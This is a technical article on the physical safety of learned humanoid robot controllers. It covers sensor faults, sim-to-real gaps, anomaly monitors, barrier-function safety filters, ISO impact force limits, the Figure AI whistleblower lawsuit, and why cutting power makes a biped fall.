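An unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to thrashing. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman put their G1 on a soft mattress, a surface that wasn't part of its training, and it still crouched and moved its arms without losing balance. A simple way to test the explanation for the suspended robot would be to run the same policy in a simulator without a floor and see whether the torques grow.

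### Bad readings and late corrections

Noisy tilt sensors can start a similar loop while the robot is standing normally. According to *HuB* (2025), a paper on extreme balancing poses, noise makes the policy's inputs inaccurate and its outputs jittery, which can lead to "a vicious feedback loop of instability".

Developers add noise during training to prepare the policy for sensor errors, but only within a limited range. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman vary each component of the gravity direction by up to 0.05, or about 3° of tilt. A sensor that has come loose and reads 10° off would be well outside that range, and its error would be constant, whereas the training noise is random.

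A stuck joint sensor can be worse because it disables the motor loop. If a shoulder sensor freezes while the target is one radian away, the arm moves but the measured gap stays at one radian, so the spring term never weakens. The measured speed is zero, which removes the damping as well. The joint keeps accelerating until it reaches the motor's speed limit, a mechanical stop or an obstacle. A sound policy doesn't prevent this, because the fault affects the motor loop below it.

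Delayed corrections can make a robot's rocking worse. *Physical AI* (2026) lists delays in sensing, in estimating the robot's position, in running the network, in communication and in the motors, and these add up. If a robot is rocking back and forth and each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late, the correction pushes the robot in the direction it is already moving and adds energy on every cycle. That delay is 250 milliseconds for a slow sway of one cycle a second, but only 50 milliseconds for a tremor at five cycles a second. Shorter delays also add some energy, but the robot stays steady as long as damping removes it faster.

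### When the real robot differs from the simulated one

A policy from simulation is tuned to a simulated body. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) names the main mismatches as the robot's mechanics and motors, its sensors, and contact with the ground. Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. In reality, *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out, friction, loads and the inertia of the motor change the result. The paper writes the relative error as

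$$\Delta P(s) = \frac{I_{\text{sim}}\,s + D}{J_{\text{real}}\,s + d_{\text{real}}} - 1$$

where $I_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real inertia, $D$ and $d_{\text{real}}$ the damping, and $s$ stands for how fast the movement changes. For very quick movements the damping hardly matters and the error approaches $I_{\text{sim}}/J_{\text{real}} - 1$. If the real joint has 20% more inertia than the simulated one, the same torque gives it about 17% less acceleration.

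The simulated motor may also produce more torque at high speed than the real one can. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, explains that the torque a motor can produce falls considerably during sustained fast running. A policy trained without that limit may command a quick recovery step that the real leg can't make.

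Motors also change during use. Heat can reduce a motor's torque, and wear adds play and friction. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) presents a model that predicted the temperatures of a legged robot's twelve motors with a typical error of just under 1 °C on runs that were not used to fit it. The study also adds heat to the reward formula so training favours movements that keep the motors cooler. A hot or worn motor seems more likely to make a robot stumble than hit someone, but a weak ankle can still set off large corrections elsewhere in the body.

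Wrong settings can make a robot's corrections stronger than they were in training. If someone installs a policy trained for a shoulder stiffness of 14.25 N·m per radian on a robot set to 40, every correction in that joint starts out 2.8 times as strong, up to the motor's limit. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that uncovered mismatched gains during the setup of the team's own G1, when there was no other sign of a problem. A "code error" of the kind heise suspected could be as small as a wrong stiffness setting.

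### Changing from one policy to another

A robot may have separate policies for standing up, walking and dancing, and switching between them carries its own risk. The new policy's first target may be far from the limb's current position. Suppose an elbow is straight and the new policy's first target is a right angle. At a stiffness of 40 N·m per radian, the controller would command 63 N·m, so a G1's elbow would immediately apply its maximum of 25 N·m. If the new policy uses a memory of recent cycles, that memory may also contain values that were absent from its training.

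Developers can avoid the jolt by moving the limb gradually to the new starting posture before the change. AgiBot's guide makes the user responsible for part of this: the user must position the head, limbs and torso correctly "to avoid damage during mode switching". The user must also keep a half-metre radius clear before the robot stands up from lying on its back. The size of this risk is unknown, because the guide is about damage to the robot and none of the recorded incidents has a confirmed link to a change of policy.

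### Correct movements with a person in the way

A motion-tracking policy that receives no information about people, such as Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's, continues a recorded kick even if a child steps into its path. The child affects the policy's input only after contact, by disturbing the robot's joint angles and balance, and training has rewarded the policy for overcoming such disturbances.

In one experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the policy, one of them with random forces on the hands, and then hung weights on the real robot's arm. With 4 kg attached, the elbow gave way by 15.5° under the ordinary version and by only 6.6° under the other, which also held 5 and 6 kg. Such training helps a robot carry boxes, but it probably also makes the arm yield less when a person is in its way.

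In another demonstration, the robot crouched, gripped a 1.5 kg box and stood up with it. It was replaying a recording and had no information about the box, so it would have made much the same movement if the box had not been there.

### Limiting torque and speed

The simplest countermeasure is to make the motors weaker. In the arm example, halving the torque reduces the hand's speed after 0.05 seconds from 4.5 m/s to 2.25 m/s. Arm motors are easier to weaken than leg motors, which need high torque to keep the robot from falling when it stumbles.

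Lower stiffness also helps limit peak torque. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared gains calculated from each joint's inertia with the generally stiffer ones common in other projects. In simulation, the stiffer gains raised the average peak torque in the upper body by 41%, from 22.8 to 32.2 N·m, with no clear improvement in accuracy. During a crouch on the real robot, they raised the peak over all joints from 54.5 to 75.2 N·m and made the ankles oscillate more, although the average torque hardly changed. The real test covered only one movement on one robot, but the simulation, which covered 1,024 movements, also showed higher peaks with the stiffer gains.

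However, softer gains don't guarantee a slower arm. The spring and damper terms of the torque law cancel at a joint speed of $K_p/K_d$ times the gap. For a gap that stays at one radian, this is 15.7 rad/s with the softer shoulder setting and 8 rad/s with the stiffer one, which has much more damping. The softer arm starts more gently but could end up moving faster if the policy keeps shifting the target ahead of it, so a separate speed limit is still necessary.

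### Training for a wider range of conditions

Developers can also widen the range of simulated conditions in training. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a policy with random pushes and varying friction, and the real robot kept or regained its balance when they pushed and dragged it by hand. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a method that disturbs the joint torques in training by amounts that depend on the robot's state. This imitates effects that changing a few numbers such as mass and friction can't reproduce. In a simulated test with flexible joints, which training had not included, the robot kept walking in every repetition. The policies also worked on TOCABI, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall, without further training.

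Too much randomisation in training lowers the best performance a policy can reach, especially in fast movement, according to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*. A policy that has to suit both a slippery floor and a rough one may be too cautious for either. It is often better to narrow the gap between simulation and reality first by measuring the real motors, as *Booster Lab* did with the T1, and then to randomise around the measured values.

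No developer can list every situation in advance. For instance, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's ranges don't include a robot hanging from a crane. They could be extended to cover this case, but only if someone anticipates it.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A monitor can check for situations that training did not cover. The policy gives little warning, since policies can "confidently" enter such states, as Munn and colleagues put it. Their system, RAPT, is a second network that runs beside the policy. It learns the normal pattern of sensor readings from simulated movement, including how much each reading usually varies. On the robot, it calculates how improbable each new reading is and raises an alarm if any single reading, or the full set of readings, is far less probable than anything in a short calibration run. A simple check also looks for values outside the normal range.

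Munn and colleagues tested this on a real G1 with pushes, collisions, extra loads, delays, motor failures and sensor readings in the wrong order. RAPT with the range check detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. Three older methods each caught fewer than a third of the abnormal runs. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but 15 normal runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. It could be well below 1% or as high as about 30%. In simulation, where the researchers allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of normal runs, RAPT detected 67% to 75% of the faults, depending on the task.

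An alarm also has to come early enough. RAPT needs only 1.6 milliseconds per calculation, but it works at 50 Hz, so it gets two or three sets of readings in the 0.05 seconds that the arm in the example takes to reach 4.5 m/s. Unusual readings also don't always lead to failure, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out and the mattress experiment illustrates. Unnecessary alarms matter more for a robot on two legs than for most machines, because stopping it can make it fall. Munn and colleagues describe RAPT as a monitor, not a formal guarantee. It triggers a response that the developers have prepared, such as a controlled fall, and does not work out a safe movement itself.

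### Filters that change a command before the robot carries it out

A safety filter sits between a controller and the motors, and changes a command only when it would lead to something dangerous. The best-known type relies on a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that assigns a number to every state $x$ of the robot. The number is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a hand that must not hit the robot's own torso, $h$ can simply be the distance between them. The filter then enforces the condition

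$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $u$ is the command, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, unrelated to the scaling factor earlier. In the simplest case this means that the hand may approach no faster than $\alpha$ times the remaining distance. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, it may approach at 2 m/s from 20 cm away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away. If the condition always holds, the distance never falls below zero. Among all commands that satisfy it, the filter chooses the one closest to the original:

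$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{desired}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The filter can't measure $\dot h$ for a command that the robot hasn't carried out yet, so it calculates it from a model of how the robot moves, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. If the real hand approaches the boundary up to $\delta$ faster than the model predicts, the filter only ensures that $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \delta$, and $h$ can fall to $-\delta/\alpha$. With an error of 0.2 m/s and $\alpha = 10$, the hand can end up 2 cm past the boundary.

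Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, measured the effect in simulation. They made the parts of a humanoid 20% heavier than in the filter's model and had its hands trace circles that would run into the torso. An ordinary filter left about half of the collisions, whatever value of $\alpha$ they tried. They then used a more robust version, which demands an extra margin:

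$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2$$

Here $\nabla h$ measures how strongly $h$ depends on the joint angles, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a larger margin. With $\varepsilon = 10$, no collisions remained when $\alpha$ was 30 or lower. When $\alpha$ was 35 or higher, the filter's commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned, so a badly tuned filter can itself produce jerky movement.

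The robust version also worked on the real TOCABI, which weighed 102 kg, although the model assumed 96 kg. It kept both hands within 62 cm of the shoulders while the robot balanced on one leg. These results are encouraging, but the controller under the filter was a conventional one that calculated forces from equations, not a trained policy. That controller also assumes contact forces at the feet, so a robot hanging from a crane would violate its assumptions too. Lee and colleagues add that several safety conditions can conflict and leave no permissible command. Loosening the conditions can make a command available again, but the safety guarantee may be lost.

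Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, argue that barrier functions are hard to build for walking robots because every footstep changes the forces, and an unexpected contact can invalidate the model. Their filter simulates the next five footsteps in full and, if it finds a collision, searches for better places to put the feet. On a simulated four-legged robot in a cluttered space, it had fewer collisions than simpler filters, but still had some even though it was given the exact position of every obstacle. It replans three times a second, which is fast enough for choosing footsteps but far too slow to stop an arm that reaches a dangerous speed in a twentieth of a second.

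Another approach calculates the set of all states from which the robot can still avoid harm. The computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables, so researchers approximate the set with neural networks. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) does this for a simulated humanoid, working directly from camera and laser-scanner data. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that the usual guarantee requires every state in the set to have some command that keeps the robot inside the set. An approximated set generally doesn't meet that requirement exactly. Their alternative methods produced fewer violations than earlier ones, but they tested these methods on a six-joint arm, which doesn't have to balance.

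Filters without a formal guarantee can still prevent many collisions. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained layer in front of a balance controller that has no information about its surroundings. The layer uses a 3D picture from the robot's own sensors to adjust the commands. In the hardest simulated clutter, the share of walks completed without a collision rose from 32% to 91%. For reaching with an object in the hand, it rose from 39% to 72%. The obstacles in these tests were objects and furniture, not people.

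*A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) reports a similar gain for a robot that copies a person's arm movements. During a rapid "rolling punch", a filter reduced the share of poses in which the robot hit itself from nearly half to about 1.3%. With the filter, the robot copied the movements slightly less exactly, and the calculation took 4 milliseconds instead of 0.8.

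Developers can also use the filter only during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a barrier function corrects the policy's commands while the policy learns, and the reward formula encourages the policy to need fewer corrections. The finished policy runs without a filter. This saves computing time on the robot, but if the robot meets a situation unlike its training, nothing enforces the condition.

Most of these filters act on commands before they reach the motor loop, and they use the same joint readings as the policy. If a shoulder sensor sticks and the arm then moves, the filter calculates the wrong position for the arm. A torque limit in the motor's own electronics still works in that case, because it doesn't use the joint position reading.

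## How hard a humanoid robot can hit a person

By a rough calculation, an H1's hand can reach 4.5 m/s in a twentieth of a second. How badly a blow at that speed would hurt depends on the mass behind the hand, where the blow lands and whether the person can move away. Safety engineers have had numerical limits for this kind of contact since 2016, but they wrote them for industrial robots and adult workers.

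### Where the limits come from

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure on the body stay below set limits. ISO first published these limits in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it merged that document into its standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The numbers are unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). Limiting contact is now a requirement, but the annex with the numbers is "informative", meaning it is guidance (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

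DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains where the pressure and force limits come from. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a survey of 180 published sources and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale.

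Experiments on people have never verified the existing force limits. In a later report, DGUV says the same of the pressure limits, but those came from an experiment that used only slow pressing. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has since used data from pendulum blows and pressing tests on more than 100 people to calculate possible replacement limits for all 29 points.

Work on a revision of the 2016 document began on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN. The project, ISO 15066-1, "Biomechanical thresholds and data", is at an early stage, coded AWI for "approved work item". The 2016 document is still the latest published edition, and its numbers remain in use for now.

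### Brief impact, clamping and the head

A person who is free to recoil gets a short blow, while someone caught between the robot and a wall may be under pressure until the robot lets go. On most of the body, the specification allows twice as much force and pressure for contact shorter than half a second than for longer contact. DGUV considers this doubling cautious because the studies behind it found factors of two or more.

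The limits for the skull and face do not double for brief contact. The limit for the face stays at 65 N, about the weight of 6.6 kg. DGUV also wants designers to rule out any contact with the head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways, and says the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

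The stricter treatment makes physical sense because the forehead has little soft tissue over the bone. It is about six times as stiff as the chest, so the same blow produces a higher force. Force is also a poor guide to concussion. Zanella and colleagues describe a separate measure that estimates concussion risk from the power of the impact.

The table gives the limits for some body regions and the stiffness that DGUV specifies for test equipment. The last column is calculated for a hand with an effective mass of 2 kg, moving at 1 m/s, that hits a body part that has no room to recoil.

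| Body region | Limit when clamped | Limit for brief contact | Stiffness | Calculated peak force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 548 N |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 387 N |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 50 N/mm | 316 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 224 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 141 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 387 N |
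| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 346 N |

An engineer can keep a factory arm at waist height, away from workers' heads. This is much harder with a humanoid, because it walks around and its hands are at the height of an adult's chest. A kick can also reach a child's head, and the one in Xiangyang hit a five-year-old in the face.

### Calculating the force of a blow

The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the soft tissue. The force peaks when the tissue is at its most compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed, and the energy of their relative motion has gone into the spring:

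$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of approach, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, $m_R$ the robot's effective mass and $m_H$ that of the body part. The reduced mass, $\mu$, is always smaller than either mass. The specification defines $m_R$ as half the mass of the robot's moving parts, plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. A 4 kg arm carrying nothing therefore has an effective mass of 2 kg.

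For a blow to the chest with $k$ = 25 N/mm and $m_H$ = 40 kg, the reduced mass is 1.9 kg. The peak force is

$$F = 1 \times \sqrt{25{,}000 \times 1.9} \approx 220\ \text{N at 1 m/s}, \qquad F \approx 980\ \text{N at 4.5 m/s}$$

The limit for brief contact is 280 N, so the slower blow is acceptable, but the faster one is three and a half times the limit. The highest permissible speed for this arm is about 1.3 m/s.

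The stiffness and the limit match the values in DGUV's table. The 40 kg is the figure for the back in *ISO/TS 15066*, as quoted by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022). Applying it to the chest is an assumption, but it hardly affects the result because the arm is much lighter than the torso. With 20 kg, the force at 1 m/s would fall only from 218 to 213 N.

Any load in the hand matters much more. If the same arm carries 5 kg, its effective mass rises to 7 kg and the force at 1 m/s rises to about 390 N, which is over the limit. The force is higher still if the whole robot walks into someone. For a 47 kg H1 moving at 1 m/s, it is about 610 N under the halving rule, or about 735 N if the robot's full mass is counted. These figures are rough because the rule was meant for arms on a fixed base, but by either one the robot would have to walk at less than half a metre per second to stay within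 the limit for the chest.

The model also gives the time from first touch to peak force, which is $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu/k}$, or about 14 milliseconds for the arm and chest. A policy running at 50 Hz updates only every 20 milliseconds, so the peak may pass before it responds. Detecting a collision can shorten the push that follows, but only low speed or a softer surface reliably reduces the first peak.

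### What the model leaves out

The model seems reasonably accurate for brief blows to the arm. *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* (Vemula, Matthias and Ahmad, 2018) compared a similar model with published tests in which a pendulum struck a volunteer. A mass of 8.65 kg moving at 0.64 m/s produced 351 N on the lower arm, and the similar model gave 360 N. Its peak forces were off by about 9% on average over five blows. However, all five blows hit the same person, the researchers had tuned the model on one of those blows, and for the lightest pendulum it gave 280 N when the measured force was 212 N.

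Four of those five blows exceeded the limits for brief contact with the arm. Exceeding a limit therefore doesn't necessarily mean a serious injury, and the 980 N in the example doesn't directly imply broken ribs. In the model, that force compresses the chest by 39 mm, and real tissue is unlikely to behave like a simple spring over that distance.

The specification is weaker on clamping. Kirschner and colleagues show that its definitions conflict when a robot hits a trapped body part and quickly retreats. One definition classes this as brief contact, and another as clamping because the person can't recoil. A 2 kg robot arm moving at 1 m/s hits a hand, which the specification counts as 0.6 kg, with about 190 N if the hand can move away and 390 N if it is lying on a table. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the trapped body part as immovable and applying the lower limit, since the usual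 calculation may underestimate the risk.

The spring model also leaves out the motor, which can keep pushing after the impact. An H1 shoulder that produces 75 N·m can press with 125 N at a distance of 0.6 m, just below the 140 N limit for a clamped chest. If the arm is bent so that the hand is half as far from the shoulder, the force doubles to 250 N. The model leaves out edges too. A narrow edge can exceed the pressure limit while the force is still low, so DGUV requires tests of both force and pressure. DGUV also requires that the robot not knock the worker over, and the model can't show whether it will.

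None of the limits were set for children. The pain study tested healthy adults, and DGUV's guidance covers only industrial systems and explicitly excludes household robots. A child's lower body mass slightly reduces the calculated force of a blow to the chest, but without knowing how much force a child's chest can tolerate, we can't conclude that the blow would be safe. The same uncertainty applies to frail older people, possibly including the spectator in Chengdu.

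### Does a G1 kick with only 100 newtons?

Press coverage puts the force of a Unitree G1's kick at about 100 N. If the leg has an effective mass of 2 kg, an assumed figure that is probably low, a kick would produce that force at a foot speed of 0.7 m/s against an adult's abdomen and below 0.5 m/s against the chest, both slower than a normal walk.

A spinning martial-arts kick is surely faster. At 3 m/s, the same leg would produce about 410 N on the abdomen and 650 N on the chest, so 100 N looks several times too low for the peak force of a real kick. It may be the force of a steady push, or an average over a longer time. Having a robot kick a force sensor would show the peak force, provided the test used the same routine that the robots perform in public.

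### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, over his dismissal. He sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02, the predecessor of the current model, showed forces far above those needed to fracture an adult skull, according to a summary by the law firm DDG. Mike Kalil's blog post on the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, puts the alleged forces at more than twenty times the human pain threshold. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot punching a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door, Futurism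 reports.

Gruendel also alleges that he presented the safety plan to two potential investors and that the company "gutted" it in the same month the funding round closed. He says he was fired in September 2025, days after warning the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, and that the company's stated reason was a "change in business direction". *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that a Figure spokesperson gave "poor performance" as the reason and said the company would refute the allegations in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial.

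No trial had tested any of these claims by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). So no court had found that the robot can fracture a skull, that the refrigerator incident happened as described or that the company cut back its safety plan.

The alleged forces are physically plausible. In the contact model, a 2 kg hand that hits the face of a 4.5 kg head at 4.5 m/s produces about 1,450 N, or 22 times the limit. But the calculation doesn't show how fast an F.02 moves, and "twenty times the pain threshold" is vague, since it could mean 1,300 N for the face or 5,600 N for a brief blow to the chest. The court may never determine how hard Figure's robots hit, because a jury could decide why the company fired Gruendel without settling that question. The test data would be far more informative, if they exist and become public.

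### Making the blow softer

Capping speed is the most effective way to limit the force of a hit, because force rises in direct proportion to speed but only with the square root of mass. Halving the arm's effective mass from 2 to 1 kg lowers the force on the chest by 28%, while halving its speed lowers the force by 50%.

To apply the right speed cap, a robot has to know what it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Panda, a light industrial arm. It could move at an average of about 1.5 m/s if it could only hit a chest that was free to recoil, but at only 0.1 m/s if it might hit a face and clamping was possible. A home robot that always obeyed the lower limit would take six seconds to reach a cup 60 cm away. One that switched between limits could move faster, but would depend on detecting people correctly.

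Humanoid arms have the advantage of being lighter than collaborative robot arms. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) puts the moving parts of two common collaborative arms at about 20 and 30 kg, which gives effective masses of 10 and 15 kg. A designer can make a limb even lighter by placing the motors near the torso, though the transmission then has to carry the force to the hand.

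Padding acts like a second spring in line with the tissue. A pad as soft as the chest lowers the peak force there by 29%. The same pad lowers it by about 62% on the forehead, because the bone is so stiff. Padding therefore helps most where the limits are strictest. It also spreads the force over a larger area. But a pad only works until it is fully compressed, and in the 4.5 m/s blow to the chest it would have to compress by almost 3 cm, so thin foam would do little against a blow that fast.

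High gearing makes an arm behave as if it were much heavier than it is, because the inertia the motor's rotor adds at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. With a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and a ratio of 100 to 1, the motor alone adds the equivalent of 2.8 kg at a hand 0.6 m from the joint. At 10 to 1 it adds only 28 grams, and the joint yields much more easily when pushed. But the same motor then delivers only a tenth of the torque, so the robot needs a larger motor or has to lift less. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* deals with a gearbox that combines a high ratio with the ability to yield.

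Software can also limit energy. Zanella and colleagues describe one method, an "energy tank", which tracks how much energy the controller may still put into the robot's movement. For the 2 kg arm and a chest that can recoil, the limit would be about 1.6 joules, while the 4.5 m/s blow carries 20 joules. They warn that a tank with too large an initial allowance gives no real protection, and that even a small amount of energy can be dangerous if the robot releases it too suddenly.

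A weaker robot is less useful because it can carry less. Suppose a designer limits an outstretched arm so that it cannot press on a face with more than 65 N. The arm can then hold up 6.6 kg at the hand, but its own weight takes up about 2 kg of this, which leaves 4.6 kg for the load. It could carry a full saucepan but probably not a heavy suitcase, and it could still press harder than 65 N with its elbow bent.

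Manufacturers could show how they have handled this trade-off by publishing contact measurements. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for industrial applications, the 2025 standard requires measurements of force and pressure, and the handbook must state the effective masses and contact areas. The standard does not cover consumer robots. Figure has reported that its robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts at household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, but this success rate does not measure how hard the robot would hit someone. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

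## Why cutting the power does not make a walking robot safe

Padding and lower speed reduce the harm from a blow, but people near a robot also need a way to stop it. An industrial arm is safe once its brakes are on and its power is off, even if its control software has failed completely.

A two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut. Brakes on every joint wouldn't prevent this, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride still topples. Safety standards treat "power off" as the safe state, but a walking robot's safe state is a balanced stance, which takes power and working software to maintain. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

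The problem is smaller for robots with more legs. The emergency stop on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ disables control and puts all joints into a damping mode, in which they resist movement. Such a robot has a foot near each corner, so it probably sinks to the floor roughly level, while a biped in the same mode tips over.

### How much energy a fall releases

A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m releases

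$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 620\ \text{J}$$

The real figure is perhaps a tenth lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some way above the floor. For comparison, the energy limit for a light arm hitting a chest was about 1.6 J. A fall releases nearly 400 times as much, although the floor usually absorbs most of it.

The head lands fastest. Suppose the robot falls like a rigid, uniform pole of length $L$ = 1.7 m that pivots at the feet. Its potential energy turns into rotation:

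$$mg\frac{L}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{mL^2}{3}\,\omega^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{head}} = \omega L = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7.1\ \text{m/s}$$

An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.8 m/s. From a lean of 5°, the pole takes about 1.2 seconds to fall and can land on anyone within 1.7 m of its base.

The robot can also hit someone as it falls. When the top of the pole has dropped to 1.2 m above the floor, roughly the head height of a seated adult, it is moving at 3.8 m/s. The effective mass at the top is a third of the total, or 23 kg. The spring model used for arm blows then gives a force of about 2,900 N on the skull, more than 20 times the limit of 130 N. The model is unreliable at such forces, but the margin is so large that the real force would probably still exceed the limit.

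Real robots bend at the knees and hips, so they don't fall exactly like poles. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls of a Unitree G1, some starting at up to 4 m/s. The peak contact force averaged about 4,000 N when the walking policy kept running until impact, and still about 3,100 N in damping mode.

Falls can also severely damage the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a 42 kg humanoid fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. Without protection, one or two hard falls caused severe damage, including cracked housings, broken circuit boards and jammed motors.

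### Where the foot has to land

To stop without falling, a walking robot has to put a foot in the right place. Engineers often calculate that place by treating the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, with the mass at a constant height $z_0$. If $x$ is the position of the mass and $p$ is the point where the foot presses on the ground, then

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{z_0}\,(x - p)$$

The mass accelerates away from the foot, and it accelerates harder the further away it gets. The solution has one part that shrinks with time and one that grows. The growing part disappears only if the foot presses at

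$$x_{\text{capture}} = x + \dot x\,\sqrt{\frac{z_0}{g}}$$

The capture point is where the robot has to step to come to a complete stop. According to *Dynamic Walking* (2020), Pratt and Hof introduced the idea independently. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, the square root of height divided by gravitational acceleration is 0.30 seconds, so the foot must land about 0.30 m ahead of the centre of mass. At 2 m/s, it must land 0.61 m ahead.

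A slow robot can stop without stepping if the capture point lies under a foot already on the ground, or between the two feet, because it only has to shift its weight. With toes that reach 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, this works up to a forward speed of 0.33 m/s. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same relation to calculate the largest push that a standing robot can absorb without stepping. For a 70 kg robot with these feet, it is 23 N·s, equivalent to a force of 230 N for a tenth of a second. After a larger push the robot has to step, but it won't necessarily fall, as *HULK* (2026) points out.

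A robot that steps later has to step further. While the robot stands on one foot, the distance from that foot to the capture point nearly doubles every 0.2 seconds. If the centre of mass is moving at 1 m/s when it is directly above the foot, the capture point is 0.30 m ahead of the foot at that moment, 0.59 m ahead after 0.2 seconds and 1.1 m ahead after 0.4 seconds. A robot of this size probably cannot step 1.1 m. *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) concludes that stronger motors and longer steps let a robot recover from more situations.

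The outcome therefore depends on when the stop command arrives. If the front foot has just landed 0.30 m ahead, the foot already covers the capture point, and the robot stops by shifting its weight forward. If the foot is still in the air, the robot has to finish the step first.

How a robot recovers from a bump also depends on which foot is in the air. If someone bumps the robot to its left while its left foot is raised, it can put that foot down further to the left. If the right foot is raised, the left leg is in the way, and the robot has to cross its legs or hop. An operator can press the emergency stop at any of these moments.

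These figures are rough because real robots raise and lower their bodies and swing their arms. *Dynamic Walking* describes the assumption of constant height as the model's biggest constraint. A trained balance controller doesn't calculate a capture point, but it still has to get the robot's foot to roughly the right place in time. Ding and colleagues add that stopping too abruptly can unbalance the robot.

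### The Siemens work cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 to test how far established machine safety can be applied to a biped. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 m space, picks up a one-inch cube and drops it off. The conveyor encloses most of the space, a light curtain guards the open side, and there is an emergency stop button. After any stop, the robot stays still until an operator confirms a manual reset.

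The safety function consists of detection (the curtain, the button and the module that reads their signals), evaluation (the safety controller) and reaction (everything that then brings the robot to rest).

The comparison uses a published Siemens design for an ordinary machine. Its reaction part consists of two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the motor power. The table gives the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) for each part of that design.

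| Part | PFHD in the reference design | In the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified devices; value not yet calculated |
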